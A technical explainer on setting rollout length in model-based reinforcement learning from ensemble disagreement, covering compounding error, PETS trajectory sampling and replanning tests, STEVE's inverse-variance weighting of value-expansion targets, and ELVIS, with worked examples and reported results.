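# Choosing rollout length in model-based reinforcement learning from ensemble disagreement

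## Imagined rollouts, compounding error and ensemble disagreement

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions, alongside real experience, to improve its behaviour. At each step, the agent observes a state s (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action a (a torque at each motor), receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state s′. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

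A model-free agent learns only from real experience and usually needs a great deal of it, which is easy to collect in a video game but hard to collect on a robot that can break. A model-based agent also trains a dynamics model, or world model, which predicts s′, and often the reward, from s and a. If the agent feeds each prediction back in as the next input, it produces an imagined trajectory called a rollout. The rollout's length, k, is the number of model steps it contains. Because no learned model is exact, a rollout that runs too long can do more harm than good. Most designers have set k by hand. Since 2018, some researchers have instead tried to derive it from the model's own uncertainty, by training several models on the same task and measuring how far their predictions differ.

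### Four uses of a rollout

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) groups model-based methods by how the agent uses its rollouts. It can use them to plan at decision time, expand value estimates, generate training data, or send gradients through the model.

A planning agent in this sense learns no explicit policy. At each real step it proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, executes only the first action, and plans again from the next state. The number of steps the agent looks ahead is its planning horizon. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced one such planner, PETS, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

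Value expansion starts from a value function, a learned estimate of the return from a given state onward. The agent could apply that function to its current state directly. Instead it rolls the model forward k steps, adds up the imagined rewards, and applies the value function V only to the state at the end:

Vₖ(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this sum as a better training target for the value function. They fixed k in advance, assuming the model is accurate to that depth.

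Dyna-style methods use the model as a source of training data. They are named after Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a simple version, Dyna-Q, in which the agent updates both its value function and the model from real transitions, then uses synthetic transitions from the model for further updates. MBPO, a more recent method introduced by Janner, Fu and colleagues in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), trains an ordinary model-free learner on branched rollouts, which are short rollouts that each start from a state the agent really visited. Any model error goes directly into the learner's training data. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) notes that Dyna-style algorithms treat imagined and real samples the same, so the quality of the model limits them.

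The remaining use depends on the model being differentiable, as neural networks are. The agent can then compute how the imagined return would change with each parameter of its policy, and adjust the parameters to increase it. Long rollouts can make this difficult even when the model is accurate. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) shows that the gradient contains a product of derivative matrices, one for each step, so it can explode or vanish over a long rollout. The paper avoids this product by training a model that outputs a sequence of future states in a single pass.

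Algorithms often mix these uses. For example, Song and Li's own method maximises a value-expansion sum by sending gradients through the model.

### How a small error grows

Compounding error is prediction error that grows because each model step starts from the mistaken output of the step before. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1 and never changes, so the true rule is s′ = s, but the learned rule is s′ = 1.02 s. The prediction is 2% too high after 1 step, about 22% too high after 10, and about 169% too high after 50.

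If the true rule is s′ = 0.9 s and the model's factor is still 2% too high, at 0.918, the relative error grows exactly as fast as before. But the state decays towards zero, so the absolute error peaks at about 0.076 around step 10 and then shrinks. If the true rule is s′ = 1.1 s, the same 2% error in the factor makes the absolute error grow without bound.

| True rule | Learned rule | Absolute error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
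|---|---|---|---|---|
| s′ = 0.9 s | s′ = 0.918 s | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.009 |
| s′ = s | s′ = 1.02 s | 0.020 | 0.22 | 1.69 |
| s′ = 1.1 s | s′ = 1.122 s | 0.022 | 0.57 | 199 |

Song and colleagues give the standard bound on a model's error after k steps, which is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). Here ε is the largest error the model makes in one step, and L is its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. With L = 0.9, the sum in parentheses stays below 10 however long the rollout is. With L = 1 it equals k, and with L = 1.1 it reaches 57 by step 20. These are worst cases, and a real rollout may do much better, but they explain why two models with the same one-step error can have very different usable rollout lengths.

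*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) supports this with experiments on simple systems. The researchers built linear systems with three state variables and set their eigenvalues, which correspond to the factors 0.9, 1 and 1.1 above. They trained neural networks on trajectories from each system and measured the error at every step of long predictions. In clearly stable systems the error soon settled at a constant level. As the eigenvalues approached 1 the predictions degraded quickly, and beyond 1 they diverged too fast to plot usefully. Across a wider set of tests, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the network's design did. This makes it hard to choose a good k from a model's test score, because the eigenvalues of a complicated robot are hard to identify and tasks such as balancing a pole take place around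 an unstable point.

Later work has reduced compounding error, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several mitigations and concludes that none eliminates it.

### The case for longer rollouts

Very short rollouts also have a drawback, because they make the agent rely heavily on the value function, which is itself a learned and often over-optimistic estimate. In the value-expansion formula with γ = 0.99, the value function's estimate has a weight of 0.99 at k = 1, so nearly all of its error carries over. As rollouts get longer, the agent relies less on the value function and more on the dynamics model, with the weight falling to 0.90 at k = 10, 0.37 at k = 100 and below 0.01 at k = 500.

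Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue for long rollouts in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agents learn from a fixed dataset, where value functions tend to overestimate actions that the data do not cover. Rollouts of 64 to 512 steps reduced this overestimation, while variants with short rollouts failed because of it. The agents with long rollouts also used other measures against model error, including a rule that ends a rollout when uncertainty rises, so the result does not justify setting k = 500 in general.

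Short rollouts also stay close to old data. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, isolated this effect by giving a Dyna-style agent a perfect model, a copy of the emulator, in six Atari games. The agent could take about 100 model steps for every real step, and the researchers varied only how these were divided, such as 100 rollouts of one step, 10 rollouts of ten steps or one rollout of 100 steps. One-step rollouts did worst in every game. In five of the six, they were hardly better than extra training on the real data the agent already had, without a model. This is because one step from a remembered state rarely leads anywhere unfamiliar, whereas a longer rollout follows the current policy into states that the older policy never reached. With an imperfect learned model, rollouts longer than one step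 still helped most, though the model's flaws made long ones less reliable.

Unfamiliar states are also where a learned model is least accurate. Training pushes the policy towards the model's mistakes whenever those mistakes look rewarding, so the policy scores well in the model because the model is wrong. This failure is known as model exploitation. Longer rollouts therefore show more of what the current policy would lead to, but they also add model error. Janner and colleagues express this tradeoff in a bound on the real return, in which one term falls as the rollout length k grows and another rises.

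### Measuring what the model does not know

Theory in this area usually measures model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot falls after a certain action with probability 0.1 and the model predicts 0.3, the distance between the two distributions over whether it falls is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It doesn't take into account how close a wrong prediction is to the true outcome. If both the environment and the model are deterministic, any wrong prediction has distance 1, even if it is off by only a millimetre.

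An agent cannot compute this distance because it does not know the true distribution. It can measure held-out error by checking its predictions against real transitions kept out of the training data, but only for states it has visited, and rollouts move beyond those states. The agent therefore needs a warning signal it can compute for any imagined state and action, which the probabilistic ensemble provides.

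Chua and colleagues build their ensemble from five neural networks. Each network trains on its own copy of the data, resampled with replacement, so some transitions appear more than once and others not at all. Each predicts a bell curve for the next state, with mean μ and variance σ². For a single state variable, the training loss on one transition is (μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ². Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the scatter in the data.

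This design separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, which the variances σ² estimate, is randomness in the environment itself, such as a gust of wind, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would vanish with enough of it. It is usually estimated by ensemble disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions for the same state and action. Suppose the five means for some next state are 0.2, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9. Their standard deviation is about 0.6, which suggests that the training data did little to constrain the prediction. Five means close to 1.1, each with a large σ², would instead suggest a well-explored but noisy part of the environment. Averaging the five bell curves gives a single forecast whose total variance is exactly the mean of the σ² plus the variance of the means.

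The predicted variances are not enough for this on their own. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's σ² takes arbitrary values on inputs far from its training data, where an agent most needs to know that the model is unreliable. Ensemble disagreement is higher on such inputs, at least in easy cases. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on data from a two-armed bandit in which every recorded pull was of the same arm. The members disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unpulled arm as about the other.

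Methods define disagreement differently, however. Ni and colleagues take the standard deviation of the means. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest distance between any two members' predictions, and other methods compare the full distributions. Values computed under different definitions are therefore not comparable.

### Four ways to limit model use

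The simplest way to limit rollout length is to fix it or to change it on a schedule during training. Feinberg and Wan's value expansion uses a fixed length k, and MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a hand-set schedule in several tasks. Neither uses disagreement to set the limit, and at any point in training k is the same for every starting state, whether or not the model is reliable there.

A stopping threshold makes a rollout's length depend on where the rollout goes. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) define a "certain region", the set of states and actions where epistemic uncertainty stays below a chosen value, and end any rollout that leaves it. They object to uniformly short horizons because these can make an agent's decisions myopic. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent did worse without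 the threshold than the baseline it was meant to improve.

Using a threshold still requires choosing numbers. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) use one when training the dynamics model, which is trained on its own multi-step predictions. They record the ensemble's disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase, then stop each later training rollout when disagreement reaches that level, with a minimum of 4 steps and a maximum of 32. This procedure gave a threshold of 0.081 for one simulated robot and 0.133 for another. On the first robot, the method needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training at a constant length of 32. A constant length of 8 saved 66% and predicted slightly better over 32 steps, but the adaptive method predicted better over 160. Most of the saving therefore came from using short rollouts, and the uncertainty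 signal helped mainly with long forecasts.

The agent can avoid a single cut-off by averaging value estimates from several rollout lengths, with weights that depend on how uncertain each estimate is. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes STEVE, the best-known method of this kind, as value expansion that interpolates between rollout lengths according to the uncertainty of an ensemble.

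A reward penalty doesn't have to shorten the rollout. The agent subtracts λ times the disagreement from each imagined reward, so a policy gains little by visiting poorly known states. How well this works depends on λ. In the two-armed example, Ni and colleagues show that a large enough λ makes the agent choose the familiar arm forever, however good the other one is.

These methods stop, weight or penalise rollouts according to ensemble disagreement, and all assume that disagreement rises with the model's error. This assumption does not always hold, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites cases in which unreliable uncertainty estimates impaired performance.

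## PETS: a fixed planning horizon with uncertainty carried along the plan

PETS stands for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It uses the ensemble described above and rolls it out by trajectory sampling, a technique that Frauenknecht and colleagues found in most of the recent model-based methods they reviewed. Disagreement among the ensemble's members affects which plan the agent picks, but not how far ahead it looks.

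### How PETS chooses an action

The agent starts with one trial of random actions, where a trial is one attempt at the task. It trains its five networks on the resulting data, runs a trial with the planner, adds the new data and retrains before the next trial. At every real step within a trial, it makes a new plan from the current state s, with a planning horizon of H steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidate plans, each a sequence of H actions, from a probability distribution.
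2. For each candidate, make 20 copies of s, called particles, and move each one H steps through the ensemble using the candidate's actions.
3. Add up the rewards along each particle's rollout and average the 20 totals. This average is the candidate's score.
4. Shift the distribution towards the candidates with the best scores, and repeat from step 1 for a few rounds.
5. Execute the first action of the best plan, record what happens and discard the rest.

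The repeated drawing and shifting is a general search technique called the cross-entropy method. Chua and colleagues compared it with random shooting, which draws every candidate from the same uniform distribution. They tested both planners on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and used the simulator itself as the model to rule out model error. Each planner had 2,500 candidates per decision. The cross-entropy method, which drew them in five rounds of 500, earned much more reward. Half-cheetah has six motors, so a 30-step plan contains 180 numbers, and uniform draws rarely land near a good combination.

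The score includes no value function. Whatever happens after step H counts for nothing.

### Redrawing a member or keeping it

Trajectory sampling moves a particle one step by drawing its next state from the Gaussian predicted by one ensemble member. In the variant Chua and colleagues call TS1, each particle gets a new random member at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

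TS1 and TS∞ make different assumptions about model error. Chua and colleagues assume that the environment's true dynamics do not change over time. If an ensemble member overestimates the force of a motor, it will probably do so at every step. TS∞ keeps each particle with the same member throughout the plan, so the particle follows one consistent version of how the environment might work. TS1 randomly picks a member for each particle at every step, so the members' errors partly cancel.

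Suppose the five members predict that a robot moves forward by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per step, with no noise. After 25 steps, the particles' average position is 25 metres under both schemes. Under TS∞, the particles are at 20, 22.5, 25, 27.5 and 30 metres, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 metres. Under TS1, the standard deviation is about 0.7 metres, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps, while under TS∞ it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

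TS∞ also lets us separate the two kinds of uncertainty at the end of a rollout. The variance among particles that share a member is aleatoric, and the variance between the members' average positions is epistemic. Chua and colleagues suggest using the epistemic part to guide exploration, but PETS does not use it. Frauenknecht and colleagues later objected that trajectory sampling adds model disagreement to the environment's randomness, so imagined trajectories scatter more than real ones.

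Because the networks' predicted variances are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, Chua and colleagues keep each one between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

### The horizon stays fixed

Since the particles spread out as a rollout gets longer, it would be easy to assume that PETS looks less far ahead when its members disagree. It doesn't. Every candidate runs for all H steps, and the designer sets H for each task. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, list the horizons they used to match PETS:

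| Task | Motors | Steps in a trial | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up and balance a pole) | 1 | 200 | 25 |
| Reacher (move a robot arm to a target) | 7 | 150 | 25 |
| Pusher (push an object with the arm) | 7 | 150 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 1,000 | 30 |

Their section on computing requirements gives a horizon of 20 instead. However, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) also takes its horizons from PETS, and its list begins with the same four numbers as the table. Later planners that predict in a learned latent space also use fixed horizons.

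*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the horizon as a way to build prior knowledge into the controller. It cites theoretical work from 2015 that favours short horizons when the model is approximate, because a shorter horizon reduces the range of policies the planner can produce.

Chua and colleagues tested the effect of the planning horizon H only on half-cheetah. In the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* (2018), they vary H after 1, 10, 40 and 80 trials of training, with five repeats. Planners that followed a single deterministic prediction did poorly when H was too large, while planners that used particles were robust to it. This suggests that a designer can safely set H somewhat too high with particles, at least on this task, but it gives no way to find the best H.

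The best horizon can also differ between tasks under the same planner. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests horizons from 1 to 8 steps. Longer horizons generally did better, but on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, performance fell slightly when the horizon exceeded 4 steps. The paper attributes this to compounding error.

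### What the spread does to a plan's score

Chua and colleagues attribute PETS's robustness to long horizons to the way its particles separate. Suppose the agent is balancing a pole, and at step 1 the pole leans left in all 20 particles. A push to the left helps every particle, so it raises the plan's score. By step 25, the pole leans left in ten particles and right in the other ten. A plan applies the same action to all of them, so a push in either direction helps ten and harms ten, and the scores come out about equal. The agent's choice then depends mostly on the earlier steps, where the particles still agree. A single deterministic rollout would predict only one lean at step 25, and the planner would tailor its plan to that prediction, however unreliable.

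This works somewhat like a shorter horizon, but the agent does not stop rollouts early. It computes the late steps and counts their rewards in full, so an action at step 25 that led to a high reward in most particles would still influence which plan it chooses.

PETS averages reward over the particles, so uncertainty can raise or lower a plan's score. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a platform. Under plan A, all 20 particles stop a metre short, so the score is 0. Under plan B, the particles stop at the same point on average but are more spread out, and two reach the platform, so the score is 1 and PETS picks plan B. If the platform were a cliff edge with a reward of −10, the same spread would give plan B a score of −1, and PETS would pick plan A. A disagreement penalty would count against plan B in both cases. The average also ignores why the particles spread out, so a gust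 of wind and a lack of data can have the same effect on the score.

Averaging gives some protection against model exploitation. If one of five members wrongly predicts a reward of 10 and the others correctly predict 0, the mistake adds only about 2 to the plan's score. Averaging gives no protection when all five members make the same mistake.

### Results on four tasks, and problems on larger ones

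In 2018, Chua and colleagues compared PETS on simulated control tasks with two model-free methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). On half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. In a workshop version of the paper, they had reported 25 times fewer than SAC. On all four tasks, PETS reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials. The learning curves show the highest reward so far, averaged over ten experiments, so they cannot fall and do not show how often a trained agent did badly.

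The researchers also replaced parts of PETS to see which ones mattered. Probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except cartpole. Overall, a single probabilistic network came next, followed by an ensemble of deterministic networks and then a single deterministic network. The method of carrying uncertainty along the plan mattered much less than the type of model, and trajectory sampling was only slightly better than simpler alternatives, such as following the ensemble's mean prediction. Carrying the uncertainty forward mattered more when the researchers added random noise to the actions on cartpole, where planners generally needed it to perform consistently.

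Janner and colleagues compared PETS with their own method, MBPO, on full 1,000-step versions of standard tasks. They report that purely model-based methods like PETS have difficulty with higher-dimensional tasks such as Ant, a four-legged robot. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. The ensemble is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between MBPO and PETS, because MBPO uses the same kind and redraws a member at each step, as TS1 does. But MBPO also learns a policy and a value function, while PETS searches for a plan from scratch at every step. That search gets harder with more motors and can't account for reward beyond H. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

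### Deciding when to replan

PETS makes a new plan at every step and executes only one action from it. In Remonda and colleagues' version, the agent generates 10,000 trajectories to choose each action in cartpole and 12,500 in half-cheetah. It could save time by following each plan for several steps, but in *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning*, replanning more often always improved performance.

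Remonda and colleagues looked for a way to tell when a plan is still good enough to follow. On cartpole, the average prediction error grew with each step the agent took without replanning. But some plans were so accurate that their error after 19 such steps was below the average error of a new plan's first step. A fixed replanning interval would cut these plans short, so the researchers tried four tests that the agent can apply after each action:

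- **Recent error:** keep the plan if the latest prediction error is within the normal range for a new plan's first step.
- **Confidence band:** keep it if the real state is within c standard deviations of the predicted state, where the standard deviation includes both kinds of uncertainty.
- **Projected states:** roll out the remaining actions once from the real state, and replan if the predicted states differ from the original plan's by more than a threshold β.
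- **Projected rewards:** do the same with the predicted rewards.

The confidence band uses the model's uncertainty most directly, but higher uncertainty makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the plan predicts a position of 1.0, the real position is 1.3 and c is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 the agent replans, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it keeps the plan. High uncertainty can therefore make the agent follow a plan for longer, while a disagreement threshold would have the opposite effect.

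The first tests used an already trained model, with ten runs for each setting. The table gives the average reward for settings that replanned at roughly half of the steps, with the exact share of steps in brackets. Higher rewards are better, including when the numbers are negative.

| Task | Replan every step | Replan every second step | Confidence band | Projected states | Projected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
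| Cartpole | 178.8 | 178.2 (50%) | 178.3 (38%) | 178.5 (52%) | 178.3 (55%) |
| Reacher | −45.9 | −46.3 (50%) | −46.6 (58%) | −46.6 (50%) | −47.0 (48%) |
| Pusher | −56.9 | −79.5 (50%) | −90.5 (43%) | −81.1 (49%) | −75.2 (51%) |
| Half-cheetah | 12,765 | 9,248 (50%) | 7,262 (52%) | 8,075 (52%) | 8,219 (54%) |

At this rate, none of these three tests clearly beat replanning every second step. All three had lower averages on half-cheetah, but results varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. The tests differed more when the agent replanned rarely. On cartpole, with replanning at about 13% of steps, the projected-rewards test averaged 177.0, the recent-error test 172.6, a fixed interval 163.6 and the confidence band 120.3.

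Remonda and colleagues conclude that their methods cut computation by 20% to 80% while keeping reward acceptable. In this first experiment, they judge each setting by the best of its ten runs, which hides some large drops in average reward. On pusher, they report that the projected-rewards test performs well while replanning at only about 10% of steps. When it replanned at 12% of steps, its best run scored −51.5, close to the −49.3 of the best run with constant replanning, but its average was −85.7, compared with −56.9 for constant replanning.

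The tests looked better in a second experiment, where the agent trained its model from scratch while skipping some replanning. On pusher, the agent using the projected-rewards test reached a reward of −49.0 while replanning at 17% of steps. This was close to the −47.9 from constant replanning and better than the −52.0 from replanning every second step. On half-cheetah, it reached 20,787, against 22,492 with constant replanning, but still replanned at 86% of steps. These rewards are the highest reached during training, averaged over only three runs.

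None of the tests changes H, but skipping replanning shortens the effective horizon. After following a 25-step plan for ten steps, the agent takes its next action with only 15 steps of lookahead. The designer also has to choose a threshold for each task. In the second experiment, the projected-rewards test compared predictions over a 10-step window on every task, but Remonda and colleagues set β to 0.05 for half-cheetah, 2 for pusher, 64 for cartpole and 512 for reacher.

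## STEVE: weighting short and long rollouts by ensemble variance

Unlike PETS, value expansion accounts for what happens after the rollout ends, so the designer has to choose the step at which to switch from the model to the value function. STEVE (stochastic ensemble value expansion) uses ensemble disagreement to make this choice separately for each training example.

### Choosing the length by hand

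Feinberg and colleagues show that a longer expansion can make the estimate more accurate. If the model is exact, the only error in a k-step estimate comes from the value function, and discounting multiplies the mean squared error by γ²ᵏ. With γ = 0.99, three steps remove about 6% of the squared error and ten steps remove about 18%. If the model is inexact, its prediction errors also affect the estimate.

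This result assumes that the value function is as accurate on imagined states as on the real states in its training data, which is usually false because older policies collected that data. Feinberg and colleagues therefore also train the value function on the imagined states along each rollout, which they call the TD-k trick. They tested it on half-cheetah, using the simulator itself as the model. Longer rollouts kept helping with the trick, though by less and less, but without it they began to hurt past a certain length, even though the model made no errors.

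In their main experiments, the researchers set the rollout length k to 10 for half-cheetah and a simulated swimmer, but to 3 for a two-legged walker that their model predicted poorly. They suggested that k could be chosen automatically using an explicit estimate of the model's uncertainty. Later that year, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced STEVE to avoid tuning k for each task.

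### How STEVE combines the lengths

STEVE starts from a real transition with reward r and next state s′. For every length k from 0 to a maximum H, it computes a training target for the value function:

Tₖ = r + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏr̂ₖ + γᵏ⁺¹V(ŝₖ)

The hats mark imagined rewards and states, except that ŝ₀ is the real next state s′. T₀ therefore uses no imagined steps and is the ordinary model-free target. Value expansion with a fixed length H uses only T_H. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes value expansion more generally as moving the value estimate towards a weighted average of targets at several lengths. STEVE is a rule for choosing those weights.

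Buckman and colleagues train four dynamics models, four reward models and four value functions. Each dynamics model produces its own rollout, and the agent evaluates each rollout with every pair of reward model and value function. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 values for each Tₖ. Their mean is the estimate for length k, and their variance σₖ² measures its uncertainty. The weights on the lengths are proportional to 1/σₖ² and sum to 1.

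Here is an example with H = 3:

| Rollout length | Mean target | Variance | 1/variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.07 |

The combined target is about 12.5, while a plain average would be 13.75. The weighted average rollout length is about 1.3.

At length 0 the reward and next state are real, so the variance comes only from the value functions. In this example their estimates differ much less for the states one step after s′ than for s′ itself, so the one-step target gets the most weight. At lengths 2 and 3, disagreement among the models raises the variance again. If the agent were in a part of the environment that its models predicted poorly, the variances for lengths 1 to 3 might be 40 times larger. T₀ would then get 86% of the weight, the average length would fall to 0.2, and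 the agent would learn almost as if it had no model.

STEVE changes how much weight each rollout length gets, but it still computes every rollout to H steps, so it saves no computation. The designer also still has to choose H.

### What the weighting rule assumes

The expected squared error of the combined target is its squared bias plus its variance. If the individual targets are independent, the variance is the sum of wₖ²σₖ², which inverse-variance weights minimize. In the example, the minimum variance would be 0.53, about half that of the best single target. Buckman and colleagues assume independence. They ignore the bias because they could not find a reliable way to estimate it.

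The targets are not independent, because a two-step rollout contains the whole one-step rollout and both rely on the same value functions. Suppose two targets have variances of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9. Inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The combined variance would be 0.67 if they were independent, but with this correlation it is 1.23, so the agent would do better to use the first target alone.

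Ignoring bias can cause larger mistakes, because an ensemble's variance does not measure error that all its members share. Suppose the correct target is 10, and the four value functions give estimates of 14.9, 15.0, 15.0 and 15.1 for T₀ and 8, 9, 11 and 12 for T₁. On average, T₀ is too high by 5 and T₁ is correct, but T₀ has a variance of 0.005 and T₁ has a variance of 2.5, so STEVE would give T₀ more than 99% of the weight. Shared errors are plausible because all four value functions learn from the same stored experience and from targets they computed together.

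### STEVE's results in 2018

Buckman and colleagues first tried STEVE on a chain of 101 states with only one action, which moves the agent to the next state. With a perfect model, STEVE and ordinary value expansion both learned the values with a fifth of the samples that a model-free learner needed. When the model instead jumped to a random state 10% of the time, ordinary value expansion diverged, but STEVE still learned the correct values with half the samples that the model-free learner needed.

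They added STEVE to DDPG, a model-free algorithm, and compared it on simulated robots with plain DDPG and with DDPG plus ordinary value expansion. STEVE matched or beat both on every task. On the four hardest tasks, including three with humanoid robots, it was the only one of these methods to learn much within 5 million frames. They ran each experiment four times.

The researchers also tested four variants on Humanoid to check whether the benefit came from the weights or from having more networks. One variant used the same ensembles as STEVE but averaged the targets equally. Two others used weights that shrink by a fixed factor with each step, and the fourth used ensembles with a fixed rollout length. All four improved quickly at first, but plain DDPG later overtook them. Only STEVE learned faster than DDPG and finished higher. It also learned faster with a larger H, even though its model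 of Humanoid was poor. These results support weighting by uncertainty over fixed weights, but each variant had only two runs.

The evidence on whether to include covariances between targets is less clear. In a footnote, Buckman and colleagues say that leaving them out made STEVE much faster to compute but slightly worse. But they also report that in the Humanoid test, DDPG overtook some variants, including one with covariances.

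It is also unclear how much the model contributed on Humanoid. On most tasks, targets with at least one imagined step received about half of the total weight. On Humanoid, STEVE stopped giving them much weight almost immediately, yet this was one of the tasks where it improved most on DDPG. Its ensemble of value functions may explain part of the gain. Buckman and colleagues later found evidence that STEVE may reduce the overestimation common in value functions, but they describe no variant that keeps the value ensemble but removes the model.

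Later methods replaced ensemble variance with other signals. For example, *Dynamic Horizon Value Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends value expansion to image-based tasks and adjusts the rollout length according to how well the model reconstructs the agent's observations.

### Value expansion with an exact model

STEVE relies less on long rollouts when the model is uncertain. If model error is what limits value expansion, an exact model should make long rollouts much more useful. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) found that longer rollouts helped when the model had no error, and concluded that better models would let agents learn from less data. But each increase in length helped less than the one before.

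*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) compared an exact model, the simulator, with a learned ensemble like the one in PETS. It tested rollout lengths of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 on five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a half-cheetah run, with nine runs for each setting.

Performance usually improved as rollouts lengthened to about 5 steps, then stayed level or fell, even with the exact model. At the same rollout length, the learned model did almost as well as the exact one. An extended version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, combined the results across tasks and found that using the exact model to compute value targets raised final performance by up to about 20%. It also tested four small Atari-like games, where value expansion did not help, even with an exact model.

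Retrace, a model-free method, performed about as well as value expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at a rollout length of 5. It builds multi-step targets from stored trajectories of real experience and reweights them to account for changes in the policy since the agent collected the data.

Palenicek and colleagues looked for other causes. The average target was almost the same at every rollout length, which suggests that the value function was already accurate on average, so longer rollouts had little to correct. But the variance of the targets grew by orders of magnitude with rollout length. This variance came from randomness in the policy, so they repeated the experiment with a deterministic policy, which removes it when the model is exact. The gains still levelled off. Averaging each target over 30 rollouts did not help either. In the extended version, they also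 changed the discount factor on the pendulum task and saw the same pattern.

They found a clearer cause when the agent sent gradients back through the rollout to improve its policy. On half-cheetah, the gradients exploded at rollout lengths of 3 or more with the exact model, and 20 or more with the learned one. Ensemble disagreement would not reveal this problem, since an ensemble of exact models would agree perfectly.

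Palenicek and colleagues say that a poor model can still hurt learning, and their experiments leave out Dyna-style methods. The agents in those experiments could also keep collecting data to correct their value functions. The agents that Ni and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset could not do this, and they did benefit from long rollouts.

However, the results do show that a model may stay accurate over longer rollouts than are useful. Palenicek and colleagues tested only fixed lengths, but we can work out what STEVE would do with an exact model. Suppose H is 30, γ is 0.99 and the value functions disagree equally about every state. Discounting makes the variance slightly smaller at longer lengths, so STEVE would use an average length of about 17. In the paper's tests, most of the benefit had appeared by a length of 5. STEVE's weights depend on how closely the estimates agree, not on whether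 a longer rollout improves on the value function.

### ELVIS: critic disagreement inside a fixed horizon

*ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that plan from camera images. Dust or an obstacle may block the view, so the world model keeps a memory of earlier observations. The planner always looks 15 steps ahead, and an ensemble of value functions, or critics, determines how much the later steps count.

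At each imagined state, ELVIS computes the critics' mean estimate μₜ and standard deviation σₜ, and combines them into the score μₜ + βσₜ, where β is a constant. It rescales this score to lie between 0 and 1 using recent rollouts, and uses the result to set a number λₜ. A high score gives a low λₜ. The return from step t is then:

Gₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λₜ)μₜ₊₁ + λₜGₜ₊₁]

The agent relies on the rest of the rollout if λₜ is 1, and uses the critics' average and ignores everything after step t if λₜ is 0. For example, if λ is 0.9 at three successive steps, whatever follows keeps 73% of its weight, ignoring the discount factor. If the third value is 0.2 instead, it keeps only 16%. The agent uses the same return to train its policy and to score plans.

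Unlike STEVE, ELVIS has no ensemble of dynamics models, and its score combines the critics' mean value estimate with their disagreement. If β is 1, a state with a mean of 10 and no disagreement scores 10, while a state with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 7. ELVIS would therefore look less far ahead from the first state, even though the critics agree about it. Du and colleagues intend the score to favour states that are valuable as well as uncertain, so a designer cannot read λₜ as a measure of trust in the model.

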